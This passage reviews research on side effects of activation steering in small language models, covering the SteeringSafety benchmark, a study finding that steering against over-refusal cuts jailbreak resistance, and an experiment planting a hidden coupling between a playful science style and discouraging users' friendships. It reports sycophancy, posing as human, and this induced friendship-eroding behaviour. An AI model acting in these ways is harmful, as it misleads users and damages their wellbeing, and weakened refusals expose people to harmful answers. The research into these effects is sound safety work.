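In the SteeringSafety benchmark, steering one behaviour often affected another differently in similar models, whereas one might expect similar effects if the two behaviours shared a mechanism. Siu and colleagues steered three small models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, then measured the effects across 18 datasets. Scores fell most for social behaviours, by up to 76%. These behaviours included sycophancy, favouring particular brands, posing as human and trying to prolong the conversation.

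Some of these side effects have a plausible cause. For example, suppressing refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic, which would make sense if the refusal direction also encodes some of their tendency to contradict users.

The effects on political opinions are harder to explain. Steering against hallucination changed how often models agreed with left-leaning statements rather than right-leaning ones, with results ranging from a 25% shift to the right to a 28% shift to the left. When the target was hallucinations that contradict a supplied text, Gemma-2-2B moved left and Llama 3.1 8B moved right. Accuracy and politics may be linked differently in the two models, but there are also simpler possibilities. If steering made a model choose statements by position instead of content, and their order was random, its answers would drift towards an even split. For a model that normally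 leans left, as most do, that would look like a shift to the right. This could explain Llama's shift but not Gemma's.

Side effects also differed between methods in the same model. Siu and colleagues used two kinds of vector to steer Llama away from unsupported claims. One also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while the other increased them. The methods added their vectors at different tokens, so the vectors weren't the only difference. But if the two kinds of hallucination had a fixed link, contradictions should have changed in the same direction both times. At least one of the side effects must therefore depend on the vector or on how the team applied it.

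Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition might explain these patterns, because features could overlap differently in different models. Their experiments don't test this hypothesis.

### When steering carries over to the wrong cases

Some side effects that look like links between two behaviours may be one behaviour appearing where it isn't wanted. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then checked whether the models kept their general ability, still refused harmful requests, and still refused them when a jailbreak came first. To protect justified refusals, they included some among the examples of desired behaviour when computing the steering vectors.

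The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for difference-in-means vectors. Safety is the share of harmful requests that didn't get a harmful answer.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32 | +1 | +1 | −8 | −15 |
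| Gemma-2-2B | +18 | 0 | 0 | +4 | −16 |

A developer who looked only at the first four columns would probably have approved most of these vectors. None of the changes in MMLU or GSM8K was statistically significant, although the tests used only 500 questions each. (Gemma's GSM8K result is uninformative because the unsteered model already scored zero by failing to follow the answer format.) But on Llama 3.1 8B, safety under jailbreaks fell from 55% to 27%. Four other steering methods also weakened resistance to jailbreaks, including one that projects the direction for justified refusal out of the vector.

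To find out why, Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations for different kinds of request. Harmful requests that began with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than ordinary harmful ones did. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer apparently harmless requests will therefore also make it more willing to answer harmful ones that begin with a jailbreak. The plot shows only two dimensions, so it may miss other differences between the groups.

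If this explanation is right, steering strengthened one behaviour, answering requests, and the model failed to distinguish requests it should answer from those it should refuse. We then don't need to assume a mechanism that links helpfulness with vulnerability to jailbreaks.

The same thing happened when they steered models to trust a supplied text over their own memory. The models followed corrected information more often, but irrelevant or misleading text also influenced them more. Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy vector similarly affected more than the behaviour it was named for, since it also made models contradict users who were right.

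### Why linked behaviours needn't involve general ability

Two behaviours can also become linked simply because a model learned about them together. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such links on purpose by training models on documents about Ducky, an invented character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. When they then trained the models only to explain science in Ducky's style, the models also began encouraging users to let their friendships fade.

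Across three invented characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23 to 93% of test answers after both stages of training, although neither stage produced it alone. It rarely appeared when the second stage taught a similar but different behaviour, such as explaining science like a teacher. In a model trained on the documents, prompting for the first behaviour also produced the second in 45 to 56% of answers, and activation steering could produce it too.

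Playful science lessons and hostility to friendship don't require a common skill. Qwen3.5-9B learned to link them from 1,000 documents that described them together, and its scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge stayed largely unchanged. This shows that behaviours can be strongly coupled without noticeably reducing general ability. It doesn't show that steering along such a link is harmless, because Hahm and colleagues ran the tests before the second stage of training, not during steering. Some of the links in ordinary models may have a similar origin, because their training data also describes characters whose traits go together.

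The large studies of side effects also suggest that coupling between behaviours is not a reliable sign of coupling with general ability. Reasoning scores barely changed in the SteeringSafety experiments, and most of the interventions that weakened resistance to jailbreaks left MMLU and GSM8K scores roughly intact. If the sign were reliable, the models with large changes in social behaviour or safety should have lost more ability. These interventions were fairly gentle, though, and stronger ones might have damaged general ability too.

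The cross-effect matrix doesn't directly measure general ability, because its 67 columns describe how a model answers, not whether the answer is correct. A change in style could still lower a benchmark score. For example, a terse model might skip steps in a GSM8K problem, and the lower score would look like a link between the steered behaviour and arithmetic.

Researchers could test for this by adding a column for GSM8K accuracy to the matrix. If the vectors that shorten answers most also lower accuracy most, they could repeat the test while requiring the model to write out every step, with enough tokens to finish. If accuracy recovered, the change in style would explain the loss. If steered models still did worse while writing out the same steps as unsteered ones, that would be better evidence that steering had disturbed the arithmetic itself, though an impure vector or overly strong steering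 could still be the cause.
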